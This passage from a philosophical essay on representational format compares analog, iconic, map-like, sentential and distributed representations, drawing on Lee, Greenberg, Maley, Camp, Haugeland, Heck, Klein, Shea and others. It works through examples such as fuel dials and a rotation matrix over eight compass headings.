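Lee and colleagues refuse to combine the measures into a total because they think there is no fact about how to weigh one against another. They also apply the measures to single features of a vehicle. A column might represent temperature by its height and cloud cover by its colour, with blue for clear skies, yellow for partly cloudy and red for overcast. The column is perfectly analog if we ignore its colour and perfectly symbolic if we ignore its height. One vehicle can therefore have two formats at once if different features carry them.

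The digital display's score of zero depends on the rule for reading it. Readers work out what a numeral means from the values of its digits and their places, without using any relation between whole numerals. If the rule were that a numeral later in dictionary order represents a higher temperature, the display would score 1, 1 and 100 without any change to what it shows or means. The makers and readers of a wall thermometer can say which rule they use, but nobody has laid down a rule for a neuron, and Lee and colleagues stay largely neutral about what rules are. On their theory, a scientist who had recorded every pairing of firing rate and stimulus would still not know whether the code was analog.

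### Rules that use the sign and rules that only list it

Greenberg also thinks the distinction lies in the semantic rules, not in the signs or their contents. His example is a dial with five settings that shows how many gallons are in a tank. In one system, each 45 degrees adds a gallon. In the other, rolls of a die determined which setting stands for which volume, so that 90 degrees means an empty tank and 0 degrees means four gallons. Both systems use the same dial settings and the same volumes, and differ only in the rule that pairs them.

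The rule for the regular dial has one clause, which divides the angle by 45 to get the volume in gallons. The rule for the scrambled dial needs five, each pairing an angle with a volume, so the angle only determines which clause applies. Greenberg calls a rule iconic if one clause covers all the signs and computes the content from the form of the sign, and symbolic if it lists the pairings. Someone who knows that 0 degrees means empty and 45 degrees means one gallon can work out what 90 degrees means on the regular dial, but not on the scrambled one. The difference in rules therefore has a practical consequence here, which it did not have for the two population maps.

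Greenberg's view also explains why resemblance isn't enough. The word "cuckoo" sounds like the bird's call, but speakers don't compute its meaning from the sound. "Cuckoo" would still be the right word for a cuckoo that only screeched. The resemblance helps explain why English has this word, but the rule for interpreting it is symbolic.

Greenberg disagrees with Lee and colleagues about isomorphism, which he finds too narrow. In a perspective drawing, parallel rails converge and equally spaced sleepers crowd together towards the horizon. The drawing depends on the scene through a uniform rule of projection, but that rule changes many of the scene's relations. Greenberg therefore requires only a "natural dependency" between sign and content, such as multiplication, projection or isomorphism, that applies in the same way to every case. Lee and colleagues could look for subtler relations that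 a drawing preserves, but Greenberg argues that for some systems, such as curvilinear perspective, no relation of resemblance is enough, however abstract.

He is also more definite about what it takes to follow a rule. The interpreter has to carry out a process whose organisation corresponds to the rule's, so someone who looks up five entries in a table is not following the rule for the regular dial. This gives scientists something to look for, but it makes format depend on how the interpreter processes the vehicle, whereas the account was meant to find format in the vehicle's structure.

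### Photographs as thermometers with more dimensions

Maley takes the mirroring account in a different direction, arguing that structural representation and analog representation are the same thing. Neuroscientists and philosophers usually give maps as examples of structural representation and thermometers as examples of analog representation. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, for instance, counts maps, but not liquid thermometers, as structural representations. Lee and colleagues agree, because people don't normally read a thermometer by comparing pairs of heights.

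In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley makes his case with a greyscale photograph. The height of the liquid in a thermometer varies with time, so time is the independent dimension and height the dependent one. A photograph's grey level varies with place rather than time, so horizontal and vertical position are its independent dimensions and grey level is the dependent one. The photograph mirrors the scene in two ways. A point to the left of another represents a point further left in the scene, and a paler point represents a brighter one.

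On this scheme, familiar representations differ only in their dimensions. A grid of thermometers across a region, read at one moment, makes a heat map, and a series of photographs makes a video. A plain floor plan has two independent dimensions and no dependent one, because a marker on it is either there or not. The primary visual cortex contains something like a photograph, since neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places in the visual field, and their activity varies with the light there.

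Maley's scheme works well for these cases, but it covers only magnitudes, properties that come in greater and lesser amounts. Lee and colleagues object that colour photographs represent hue by hue, and hue is not a magnitude, since nothing has more hue than anything else. Maley could answer that a colour photograph combines three layers of light intensity. Diagrams of sets are harder for him to explain. In an Euler diagram, a circle for cats lies inside a circle for animals because all cats are animals. Greenberg treats this as an isomorphism between the arrangement of the circles and the relations among the sets, but neither inclusion in a circle nor membership in a set is a matter of degree. The family tree that Camp proposed for baboons raises the same problem, at least where it represents kinship and not rank. Maley has to put such cases in some other category, and then his claim that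 the two kinds are one depends partly on how he chooses to use the word "structural".

### Are maps a kind of sentence?

Maps have symbols as well as spatial structure, and some philosophers have concluded that they work like sentences. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi proposed in 1999 that colouring a region of a map is like applying a predicate to a name. On this view, colouring a region blue is like saying that it is water. Blumson's *Maps and Meaning* begins with the point that people can understand indefinitely many new maps, just as they can new sentences. In both cases, it seems natural to explain this ability by their knowledge of how the meanings of the elements combine.

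In *Predication and cartographic representation*, Rescorla argues against Casati and Varzi by considering what a map leaves blank. If a map uses a symbol for mountains, readers take an area without the symbol to have no mountains. But someone who says that there are mountains north of the river has said nothing about the land to the south. Rescorla concludes that placing a marker on a map combines meanings differently from applying a predicate to a name.

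*Maps and Symbols* (Futility Closet, 2022) retells the philosopher Ben Bronner's counterexample to the idea that a blank area on a map means absence. If a map shows some national capitals and not others, readers infer that the map is incomplete, not that the missing capitals don't exist. So what a blank area means depends on which features the map is supposed to show in full. Words can work the same way. A doorman can infer from a guest list that people whose names are missing aren't invited, although the list consists entirely of names. Blank space therefore looks like weak evidence of a separate map-like format.

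Camp (2018) has a better argument, because it concerns how elements combine and not what readers infer from gaps. She takes propositional structure, the structure of sentences, to be digital (its elements are discrete), universal (it can combine elements on any subject), asymmetrical (the combined elements play different roles, as subject and predicate do), and recursive (a combination can become an element of a larger one). She finds little positive evidence that maps have these features. Maps arrange their elements without a hierarchy, and each element bears on all the others.

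The names on a seating chart are as symbolic as words, but their positions on the page represent where people sit. If a teacher moves one name on a chart of ten, its spatial relations to the other nine can all change at once. Greenberg attributes this to the page, where placing a third point at a chosen position relative to one of two existing points also fixes its position relative to the other. The spacing between the words in "Alice is tall and Ben is short" has no such effect. Greenberg therefore classifies the names as symbolic and their arrangement as iconic.

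Camp's view allows maps to have a logic. She accepts that many maps have a formal semantics, and has argued that mapmakers could extend them to express negation, disjunction and even quantification. Blumson's point about new maps doesn't undermine her view, because elements can combine systematically without combining the way words do in a sentence. She had already complained in *Thinking with maps* (2007) that philosophers theorise about the mind as if language were the only model.

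### Too many correspondences

Every account in this family faces the difficulty that some structural correspondence nearly always exists. Maley shows this with a scrambled thermometer, on which 0° corresponds to 12 cm, 1° to 44 cm and 2° to 5 cm. He defines a new relation on heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, and the mapping then preserves order. The same method works for any such pairing, so although four temperatures can be paired with four heights in 24 ways, we can define a relation for each that makes it an isomorphism.

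One response is to count only natural relations. Maley requires the ordinary order of the magnitudes, Greenberg requires dependencies that "carve abstract reality 'at the joints'", and Lewis relied on a similar idea. Lee and colleagues leave open a second response, which is to accept the scrambled thermometer as analog and explain why it doesn't seem so. Creatures that perceived the world in terms of the gerrymandered relation might find our thermometers odd instead. This response would make an internal state's format depend on very little, since any code could count as analog if someone wrote its rules with a suitable relation.

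Even natural relations are easy to preserve, though. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes a simplified cricket nerve cell that is on when a bat's ultrasound is present and off when it is absent. The cell's firing rate might be 50 times higher when it is on, and the ultrasound might have 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. "Higher than" is a natural relation, and the cell preserves it, but few would call the cell a map of sound. In his view, a traveller who uses a map to get from Paris to Berlin relies on the relations between the dots, whereas the cricket only needs to respond to each state of the cell.

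Activation vectors have a further problem, because natural relations between them can disagree. Suppose two units of a network represent three towns by the vectors (1, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 1). The first town is nearer to the third by distance, at 1 against about 3.2, but nearer to the second by angle, which many analyses of networks use, at about 14 degrees against 45. The vectors give two different maps of the same towns, and nothing in them favours either map, which is why many philosophers add that a correspondence counts only if the system exploits it.

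## Do different formats represent different kinds of content?

Accounts that look for format in structure usually allow the same content to come in several formats. The two population maps that Lee and colleagues describe represent the same densities and differ only in the rule for reading them. Haugeland denied that pictures and sentences can share a content. In "Representational Genera" (1991, reprinted in *Having Thought*, 1998), he argued that they belong to different genera, or broad families, because they represent different kinds of thing. On his view, no description of a dog, however detailed, has the same content as a photograph of the dog.

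### Recording a description and translating it

Haugeland opposed what he called the canonical account. It holds that a sentence and a picture can have the same content and differ only in how they relate to it, as Martin Roth explains in The Brains Blog's *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. If so, converting one into the other might seem easy, and Haugeland examined some conversions that look easy.

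One way to turn a written description into a picture is to photograph it. The camera doesn't need to understand the language. But a photograph of a page with the words "the dog is asleep" represents black marks on white paper, and it would be just as accurate if the dog were awake. Haugeland concluded that the photograph records the description without representing what the description represents. Someone who can read may recover the description's content from the photograph, but the photograph itself doesn't have that content.

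People can make the same mistake in the other direction. A program could convert a photograph of the dog into a list of sentences such as "the patch in row 40, column 12 has brightness 9", and another program could rebuild the photograph from the list. But the sentences are about patches of the photograph, not about a dog.

A detective who describes a photograph of a crime scene is translating, because she has to work out which patterns of light come from a knife and which from a shadow. Haugeland thought this takes "wits", meaning background familiarity with the world, because the photograph lacks much of the content that the description needs. A representation's skeletal content is what it represents before a viewer fills anything in.

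Haugeland's example is a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background, which seems to represent the same fact as the sentence "the Earth is round". The sentence picks out a particular object and one of its properties, whereas the skeletal content of the silhouette is only a pattern of light and dark from some point of view. If the Earth were transparent or as bright as its background, the sentence would still be true but the silhouette would be inaccurate. A flat disc facing the viewer would also match the silhouette. Each leaves out some of what the other represents, so a mindless conversion between them cannot supply the missing part. A neural network that captions photographs is not a counterexample, because its training on captioned pictures gives it something like the background knowledge that Haugeland had in mind.

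This argument shows that the contents differ, but not that they differ in kind. "The Earth is round" and "the Earth is bright" each leave out what the other represents, yet both are sentences. Needing background knowledge isn't a reliable sign of a difference in kind either. A translator putting "river" into French has to know whether the river flows into the sea, which usually makes it a "fleuve", or into another river, which makes it a "rivière". Yet English and French sentences belong to the same genus. And some changes of format need no background knowledge, as when a spreadsheet program draws a graph from a table of temperatures. Haugeland's case therefore depends on his further claim that the contents of pictures and sentences have different basic elements.

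### Contents that stand alone and contents that depend on relations

According to Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, Haugeland held that each genus of representation represents a different kind of element. Logical representations, such as sentences, represent absolute elements, which stand by themselves. Iconic representations, such as pictures, represent relative elements, which are tied to their relations with other elements. Distributed representations, which are common in neural networks, represent associative elements, which are linked by similarity or by patterns of stimulus and response.

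The sentence "the fridge is white" represents the same fact whatever other sentences surround it. A grey patch in a photograph represents a place that is darker than its neighbours and lies in a certain direction from them. A graph of temperature over time is iconic for the same reason, although it looks nothing like a change in temperature. Kulvicki, in a 2014 post on the philosophy of art blog Aesthetics for Birds, adopts Haugeland's iconic genus and includes graphs in it, but defines it by how features of the vehicle map onto features of the content. The representations Haugeland calls iconic can therefore be grouped together without accepting his explanation of what unites them.

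Maps provide a stronger argument for relative contents. Heck's *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* considers the mental maps people use to find their way. Suppose a walker's map places a bakery on a corner, and she finds a bank there instead. When she replaces the bakery's marker with one for the bank, she changes many of the spatial relations that the map represents. If the map's content were a long list of statements about these relations, nothing would determine the order of the list, and it would be hard to see why so many statements change together. Heck concludes that the content is a spatial distribution, roughly a geometrical arrangement of things.

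Heck argues that the contents we assign to mental states should reflect the relations among those states that explain behaviour. A sceptic might object that contents are only abstract objects that theorists use as labels, so any convenient ones will do. Heck replies by comparing contents with the numbers we use for temperatures. Almost any large enough set of objects could label temperatures, but the real numbers have a natural order that matches the order from colder to hotter. Beliefs combine in ways that maps don't. For example, someone can believe that either the bakery or the bank is on the corner, but Heck holds that no map is the disjunction of two maps or the negation of one.

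The philosopher Alex Grzankowski replies in *Pictures Have Propositional Content* that pictures might express some propositions even if they can't express negations. A proposition is something true or false that a declarative sentence can express. Pirahã, a language spoken in the Amazon, may have a similar limit, since some researchers report that it lacks words for certain numbers. If so, its speakers can't use it to state that there are fifteen coins on a table, but its sentences still express propositions.

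Grzankowski also thinks that people negate pictures all the time. Someone can hold up Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's coronation and say "This is not how it was." Negation applies to propositions, he argues, so the painting must supply one. The philosopher Tim Crane, who denies that pictures have propositional content, could reply that the speaker only refers to the painting's content and then describes it. Grzankowski answers that someone can say "That's possible" about a picture of a man jumping over a moving car, and on the usual account "possible" applies to a proposition. But people also say "That's possible" while pointing at a narrow parking space, which has no content. Listeners supply the proposition that a car would fit, and they may do the same with the picture. Haugeland attributed this kind of filling in to wits.

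Grzankowski is inclined to identify a picture's content with the set of possible situations in which it would be accurate. On this view, the sets for the silhouette and "the Earth is round" overlap, and the two have the same kind of content. Heck objects that this doesn't explain why only some sets can be the content of a map. A single map can have as its content the situations that fit both of two maps, but generally not those that fit at least one of them. Grzankowski suggests that the explanation may lie in how pictures represent. If they represent partly by looking like things, they can't depict a disjunction, because nothing looks disjunctive.

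This leaves Heck and Grzankowski closer than their titles suggest. Heck accepts that the kind of content a state has very plausibly depends on the structure of the underlying representation, so a map has the kind of content it does because of how it is built. Heck denies only that facts about vehicles could replace facts about content. To explain why someone looks for her keys in the kitchen, we have to mention what her mental map represents, as well as its markers and their arrangement. If this is right, pictures, maps and sentences have different kinds of content, but that difference can't fix their format, because it depends on a difference in structure.

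### What "distributed" means

Haugeland's third genus came from connectionism, the research programme that models the mind with networks of simple units. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call a representation local if it uses one unit for each thing represented. A network with a local code for three animals has a cat unit, a dog unit and a horse unit. In a distributed representation, units and things do not match one to one.

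Distributed representation covers at least two cases, which researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, call composition and superposition. With composition, the code for an animal combines features that have their own units, so a unit for "large" and a unit for "tame" can both help represent a horse. With superposition, contents share units in a way that doesn't give each unit its own meaning. The philosopher Tim van Gelder had already argued in his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, that superposition is the essence of distribution. In his sense, a representation is distributed when the same resources represent several contents at once.

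A very small network can show how this works. Suppose it has two input units and two output units, and must link the input (1, 1) to the output (3, 1) and the input (1, −1) to the output (1, 3). Four weights are enough. The first output unit adds 2 times the first input to 1 times the second, and the second output unit adds 2 times the first input to −1 times the second. Both associations depend on all four weights. If the weight of 2 into the first output unit drops to 0, the outputs become (1, 1) and (−1, 3), so both are wrong.

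By 1991, van Gelder thought superposition covered nearly all the standard examples of distribution, "whether these are drawn from the brain, connectionism, psychology, or optics" (quoted in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*). The textbook cautions that superposition doesn't always separate connectionist representations from classical, symbolic ones, for instance where a concept is a collection of features.

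If superposition is what makes a representation distributed, then "distributed" describes how contents share a vehicle, whatever the contents are, and isn't another kind of representation alongside pictures and sentences. The rotated code for a nine-patch image, for example, is distributed in this sense but still represents the same image. Ferrone and Zanzotto's survey *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (2017) likewise describes "a strict link" between distributed vectors and discrete symbols, though whether a vector can have the structure of a sentence is a further question.

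Van Gelder thought distribution was more than a detail of implementation, as the title of his *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990) shows. In *Distributed vs. local representation*, he also allowed that theorists may be wrong to define distribution by how items correspond to resources, and mentioned Haugeland's proposal as an alternative.

If Haugeland's proposal is right, the small network should represent something that a symbolic representation of the same associations leaves out. A table with two rows could list the two associations, but it would have no entry for the input (1, 0). The network responds to this input with (2, 2), which is halfway between its two stored outputs. Perhaps, then, the network represents a pattern that extends to new cases, while the table represents only two pairs. But one line of algebra also covers all the cases, since it gives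 the output (2a + b, 2a − b) for the input (a, b). A defender of Haugeland could reply that the formula only describes the associative content, as Crane says of sentences about pictures. This reply is hard to test without an independent way to tell describing a content from having it. Superposition is a feature of the vehicle, and it gives a clearer account of what is distinctive about the network.

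### The thing represented and the way it is presented

A reader of Roth's post asked what Haugeland meant by "content". If content is what a representation refers to, a picture and a sentence can share it, since both can be about the same dog and its brown coat. If content is the way the thing is presented, pictures and sentences may well differ in content, but then the claim that they do sounds like a thesis about format.

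In reply, Roth cited a footnote, added in 1997, in which Haugeland admits that his essay's use of "content" is not entirely standard. In the essay, content is the represented object itself, "but as it is represented to be". It is a possible object, which may or may not match anything actual. This is narrower than the thing referred to, because a photograph and a sentence about the same dog can represent it as having different properties. It also differs from a mode of presentation, because it is on the side of the world, not the mind.

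The footnote makes Haugeland's thesis coherent, but it doesn't make content a reliable guide to format. We can compare contents in his sense by asking what would make each representation accurate. By this test, the silhouette and the sentence differ in content, as he claimed. But Greenberg's two fuel dials are accurate in exactly the same conditions, even though one follows a uniform rule and the other, scrambled dial follows an arbitrary list. Haugeland could say that the uniform dial represents each volume as more or less than the others, whereas the scrambled dial represents five separate volumes. But the only evidence for this difference in content is the difference in the rules, so the difference in content can't explain why the dials differ in format.

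The dials are also a problem for Peacocke's narrower view that analog representations are those that represent magnitudes. Both dials represent volumes, so both should be analog, and so should the sentence "the tank holds three gallons". A defender could require that the magnitude be represented without a number or a unit, as when someone sees that a shelf is deep enough for a book without knowing either size in centimetres. This would exclude the sentence and the digital thermometer, but not the scrambled dial, because a list can pair positions directly with amounts of fuel. Colour photographs raise the opposite problem, because they are analog but the hues they represent are not magnitudes. Peacocke's condition may describe what analog representations are mostly good for, but it doesn't distinguish them from other representations.

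### A continuum from models to sentences

Another reader of The Brains Blog doubted that there are separate genera. He proposed a continuum from a full-scale model, which mirrors every feature of a scene, to a sentence. A photograph loses the third dimension. A drawing may reduce a nose to a dot, which preserves only the nose's position relative to the rest of the face. The London Underground map preserves fewer and more abstract relations, and a graph fewer still. In a sentence, perhaps only the link between subject and predicate mirrors anything, namely the link between an object and its property. He thought the difference was therefore more one of format than of content. A picture is hard to match with a single sentence because it represents too much, and the nearest equivalent would be many sentences.

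Roth objected that adding sentences to a description doesn't make it any more like a photograph. A photograph of his cat Sketchy has no subject and predicate, and doesn't represent that Sketchy is a cat, so more sentences only add the wrong kind of content. This gives some reason to doubt that a picture is equivalent to a long description, but it doesn't rule out intermediate cases, and the Underground map is clearly one.

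However, such cases may be mixtures rather than halfway points. The station markers on the Underground map work like the names on a seating chart, while their order along a line represents the order of the stops. The drawn length between two markers is a poor guide to the distance between the stations. Heck reports that Peacocke allows a similar mixture in vision, where some of the content is always non-conceptual but concepts may also appear. If so, the reader's continuum measures how many of a vehicle's features represent by their relations, from none to nearly all. There is usually a definite answer to whether a single feature, such as the position of the dot that stands for a nose, represents in this way.

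## Can format be defined by how later processing uses the vehicle?

Content turned out to be a poor guide to format, and structure often determined the format only once we specified what process reads the vehicle. Use-based accounts start with that process and hold that what it does, or can do, with a state determines the state's format.

### Structures and the processes that suit them

The column method for multiplying 47 by 23 works because the place of each digit shows whether it counts ones or tens. The same steps don't work on XLVII and XXIII, although the numbers are the same. The vision scientist David Marr wrote in 1982 of "the duality between representations and processes". Klein takes this to mean that we can't understand an algorithm and the format of its data separately.

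According to Lande, Stephen Palmer (1978) is one of several theorists who assume that claims about how a mental state is structured explain nothing and can't be tested without a specific model of the processes that act on the state. Lande disagrees, partly because of how people see triangles. An equilateral triangle can seem to point towards any of its three corners, but when people see several identical triangles as one group, they see them all pointing in parallel directions. One explanation is that representations of single triangles can combine into a representation of a group only if the directions they represent are parallel. This explanation predicts what people can and can't see, and it assumes nothing about how the visual system works out a direction. Lande still accepts that a given structure allows only some operations, so what we learn about structure limits what we can say about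 processes, and vice versa.

This dispute is about evidence, so even if Palmer's side were right, it wouldn't follow that format consists in processing. Doctors could once identify viruses only by the illnesses they caused, but a virus is not an illness. Use-based accounts need a separate argument that the operations make a format what it is.

### Formats as operations

Klein finds such an argument in computer science. In programming, a list is an ordered collection of items, and a set is an unordered one. A program can sort a list, but sorting a set makes no sense. Adding an item to a list always produces a different list, but adding an item to a set changes nothing if the item is already there. Klein suggests distinguishing formats by the core operations we can perform on their instances and by what those operations leave unchanged.

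His clearest example is the pair, which he takes from a programming textbook. One operation joins two objects, a second recovers the first object and a third recovers the second. Any three procedures that work together this way provide pairs, whatever happens inside the machine. A program could store the pair (3, 1) as the number 24, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. Counting how many times 2 divides 24 gives back the 3, and doing the same with 3 gives back the 1. The number 24 doesn't look like a 3 followed by a 1, but it works as a pair with these operations.

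Klein calls such formats content-neutral, because a program can sort a list that represents nothing. Programmers can also build complex formats from simple ones. A graph, which is a set of points joined by links, needs operations that add points and links, and a guarantee that every new link has a point at each end. A photograph of a graph may carry the same information, but it doesn't support these operations, so Klein doesn't count it as a graph. He thinks that if brains contain maps, they probably build them in a similar way from more basic neural operations.

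This approach fails to account for the effort that processing takes. In the number code, the pair (100, 100) becomes a number with 78 digits, and recovering the pair by repeated division takes far longer than reading two stored items. Researchers began to talk about formats partly because of such differences. Klein says that operations and what they preserve only "partly" define a format, so he could add a condition about effort, but he would then have to say something about the vehicle.

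### Computational profiles

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani start from the vehicle. Their first thesis, T1, is that a format is the computational profile of a representational system or subsystem, whether in a brain or a machine. Their second, T2, is that two kinds of constraint determine this profile: inner constraints on the values each vehicle can take, and outer constraints that one vehicle's value places on the values of others. They compare vehicles to the limbs of an action figure. An arm that stops only at preset positions illustrates an inner constraint, and a leg that drags the other leg along with it illustrates an outer one.

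The theses don't mention pictures, maps or sentences. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, give an example of how comparisons with public representations can mislead. People can follow an object while its colour or shape changes, and some theorists explain this by a pointer in the visual system that works like the word "this". Andrew Rubner and Vernazzani propose instead that the visual system uses whatever properties are available, such as position, colour and shape, and keeps tracking the object as long as at least one of them carries over from each moment to the next. If they are right, the comparison with language suggested a pointer that vision doesn't need.

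The two philosophers can class their account as vehicle-based because the available operations follow from the constraints, which are facts about vehicles. But the account still depends on use, because only differences that later processing responds to count as differences in value, as with the voltages in a digital computer.

### Eight headings on a circle

Suppose an animal tracks which way it is facing with two activations. It distinguishes eight headings, and their vectors are evenly spaced round a circle, with north at (1, 0), northeast at (0.71, 0.71), east at (0, 1) and so on to northwest at (0.71, −0.71). The inner constraints limit each activation to five values: 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1. The outer constraints allow only eight of the 25 combinations of these values. When the first activation is 0.71, for instance, the second must be either 0.71 or −0.71.

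When the animal turns 45 degrees clockwise, it has to update the vector. One process does this with a rotation matrix, a grid of four numbers. If the old activations are *x* and *y*, the new ones are 0.71*x* − 0.71*y* and 0.71*x* + 0.71*y*. The same matrix takes north to northeast, northeast to east, and so on for every heading.

Another process uses a table with eight rows, each of which pairs a point with a label such as "east". It finds the row whose point is nearest to the current vector, moves to the next label in compass order, and writes the point for that label. If the vectors are exact, both processes give the same result for every heading, so we couldn't tell them apart by watching the animal turn.

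Now swap the points for east and west and leave the others alone. The rotation gives the following results.

| Heading before the turn | Its point after the swap | Point after the rotation | Heading at that point | Correct heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | Northeast | Northeast |
| Northeast | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | West | East |
| East | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | Northwest | Southeast |
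| Southeast | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) | South | South |
| South | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | Southwest | Southwest |
| Southwest | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) | East | West |
| West | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | Southeast | Northwest |
| Northwest | (0.71, −0.71) | (1, 0) | North | North |

The rotation is now wrong for four of the eight headings. The table process would also make mistakes if we left its rows unchanged, but correcting only the points for east and west makes it work for every heading again.

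No correction to the matrix would help. The point (0, 1), which now stands for west, is 0.71 times the northeast point plus 0.71 times the southeast point, and multiplying by a matrix preserves weighted sums. So any matrix that takes northeast to east and southeast to south must take west to southwest instead of northwest.

A single matrix can still take each heading to the next under some rearrangements. If successive headings are three points apart on the circle, for example, a rotation of 135 degrees works. In general, north can go at any of the eight points, and the other headings can follow in steps of one, three, five or seven points. This allows 32 of the 40,320 possible arrangements.

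### What the rotation relies on

Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, draws a distinction similar to the one between Greenberg's two fuel dials. He calls a family of representations organised if one systematic function pairs similar vehicles with similar contents, and nominal if each pairing is set separately. Paul Revere's lanterns, one if the British came by land and two if by sea, were nominal. The honeybee dance is organised, since more waggles mean that the nectar is further away.

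When a family of representations is organised, one mechanism can deal with the whole family, including new cases. Even if no bee had ever found nectar at 400 metres, a four-waggle dance would send the others to the right distance. Small errors in the vehicle also do little harm, as on the ordered population map. Shea adds that organised families can interact to perform computations. If the firing rates of two neurons represent the numbers of items in two groups, a third neuron that adds the rates will represent the total.

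The heading circle has the same advantages. If the animal faces 20 degrees east of north, the vector is (0.94, 0.34) and the rotation gives (0.42, 0.91), the correct 65 degrees. The table process treats 20 degrees as north and returns northeast. For 360 headings one degree apart, the table would need 360 rows, while the matrix would still have four numbers. The table's one advantage, though, is that it removes small amounts of noise by moving each vector to the nearest stored point, if the animal only ever faces in the eight directions.

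Even the table process, which doesn't need the original order to work, makes smaller errors with it. Suppose noise pushes the vector for northeast more than halfway towards (0, 1). With the original layout, the table process mistakes northeast for east, an error of 45 degrees. After the swap, it mistakes northeast for west, an error of 135 degrees.

Shea distinguishes organisation from structural representation, in which a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things. Bees respond to one dance at a time, never to the relation between two, so he counts the dances as organised but not structural. The rotation also works on one heading at a time. If the animal had to judge how far it was from facing home, a process could multiply the matching activations for its current heading and the home heading, then add the products. For north and northeast, this gives 0.71, the cosine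 of 45 degrees, so the angle between two vectors would represent the angle between two headings. After the swap, the same calculation would put northeast and east 135 degrees apart.

### Bare, detected and exploited structure

"Format depends on structure" can therefore mean three things. It can mean that format depends on the physical organisation of the vehicles, whether or not anything responds to it. It can mean that format depends on the organisation the system is sensitive to, so that changing it would change what happens next. Or it can mean that format depends on the organisation a process exploits, which it relies on to get the right result. The heading circle with exact vectors is an example that distinguishes these three meanings.

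| Process and layout | Do the vectors lie on a circle? | Does the result depend on their order round it? | Does the process get turns right because of that order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, original layout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Table, original layout | Yes | No | No |
| Rotation, east and west swapped | Yes | Yes | No, it fails for four headings |
| Corrected table, east and west swapped | Yes | No | No |

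All four cases have the same format on a purely physical reading, and also on Klein's definition, at least as far as the operations go. Each case is a ring of eight positions with an operation that moves one step, and eight steps always lead back to the start. Klein's formats are content-neutral, so it doesn't matter which heading is at which position.

For Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, a vehicle's computational profile depends on which changes in the vehicle a process is sensitive to. Every small change in the vector is a change of value for the rotation, but the table process distinguishes only eight values, one for each region around a stored point, so the two processes give the circle different profiles. Swapping east and west changes neither profile, because contents play no part in the constraints, which stay the same. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani would presumably say that the swap makes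 the profile less suitable for the task. This is reasonable, but it means that format explains the rotation's failure only together with the contents. For Shea, by contrast, the swap destroys the organisation.

Only the last column of the table shows which animals can keep their bearings with four numbers. So if format is supposed to explain why some tasks are easy, exploited structure is the best candidate here. However, someone could object that exploitation is too easy to find. After the swap, the rotation still does something regular, turning four headings by 45 degrees and the other four by 225. If we were free to reassign the contents, we could also describe the rotation as a perfect calculation of something else.

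Shea answers a general version of this objection by limiting which contents count. The regularity among vehicles must be a real feature of how one state causes the next. The vehicles must also have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, as when a firing rate correlates with the number of objects in view. We then ask which calculations the process could perform with those contents, and the system's tasks narrow the answer further. In the swapped circle, the vectors correlate with headings, and no single turn would produce the changes that the rotation makes. Shea admits that this method identifies what a system could use, and that a full account of what it does use must wait for a theory of content.

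### Too many formats

If every difference in constraints produced a new format, a circle of eight headings and a circle of nine would have different formats, and two brains might never share one. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani welcome some of this variety. They expect many formats to have no public counterpart, because profiles can differ by degrees in several respects. These include density, which Goodman made a condition of analog systems, and repleteness, the number of dimensions in which a vehicle can vary.

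They suggest that remembering an event involves a change in both. Someone who attends a birthday party first represents the shape and colour of the cake in a dense, replete format. The brain then stores only the gist (there were other children, it was afternoon) in a format with fewer values and dimensions. To recall the party, it has to return to a richer format, and it fills in the missing detail from general knowledge of birthday parties.

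They reply that formats are clusters of similar profiles with fuzzy boundaries, like many kinds in biology. How finely we divide them depends on what we want to explain, so format is partly relative to our interests, but the grouping need not be arbitrary. For example, we would group circles of eight and nine headings together to explain why one matrix is enough for any turn, but separate them to explain how many headings an animal can distinguish.

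Klein has a neater answer, because a list of three items and a list of four support the same operations and are both lists. He also groups formats into broad families: sets, whose items have no order; lists, whose items have one complete order; and graphs and similar formats, which have more structure than a single order. The drawback is that his account ignores how much effort operations take, which is why it allowed a single number to count as a pair.

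### One vehicle, two readers

The animal might use the rotation to update its heading and the table to choose a call that tells others which way it is facing. If format depends on use, the same vector would then have a graded format for one process and, at the same moment, a format with eight separate symbols for the other. The same problem arose with the mercury thermometer, when a person read its height and a heater responded only to contact.

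A defender of use can accept the result, and Shea describes cases in artificial networks that show how natural it can be. If later layers divide activation space into ten regions and ignore differences within each region, the regions work as symbols. But a vector's position within its region might also represent the size of the individual it stands for, and later layers might use that too. The same vector would then work as a symbol for one purpose and as a graded quantity for another. The region and the position within it are different features of the vector, though, so a defender of structure could say the same.

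The heading circle is a harder case because both processes read the same feature, the position round the circle. The defender of use has to say that format is always format for some process. This seems acceptable for explaining what one process does, but it is less satisfying for explaining why the two processes work so well together, since the obvious explanation is that they read a single circle. The defender can reply that the circle belongs to the medium, and that the medium explains why both formats are available.

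### Does use need structure to explain it?

The rotation works because the points are in the right order. If having a circular format just meant that a rotation works on the vectors, the format could not explain why the rotation works. This is a serious objection to defining format only by which operations succeed.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani avoid this problem because they define format by constraints on the vehicles, which explain why some transformations are available and others are not. Klein can avoid it by separating the question of what makes something a certain kind of thing from the question of how it does its job. Some corkscrews have levers and others have only a handle, but they are all corkscrews because of the job they do, and the shape of each one explains how it does that job. Similarly, something might be a pair because a certain set of operations can be performed on it,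 while the way a program stores the two objects explains how those operations succeed. On this reply, structure explains how a vehicle comes to have its format, even though use defines the format. A defender of structure may think this concedes most of what matters.

### Memories that nothing reads

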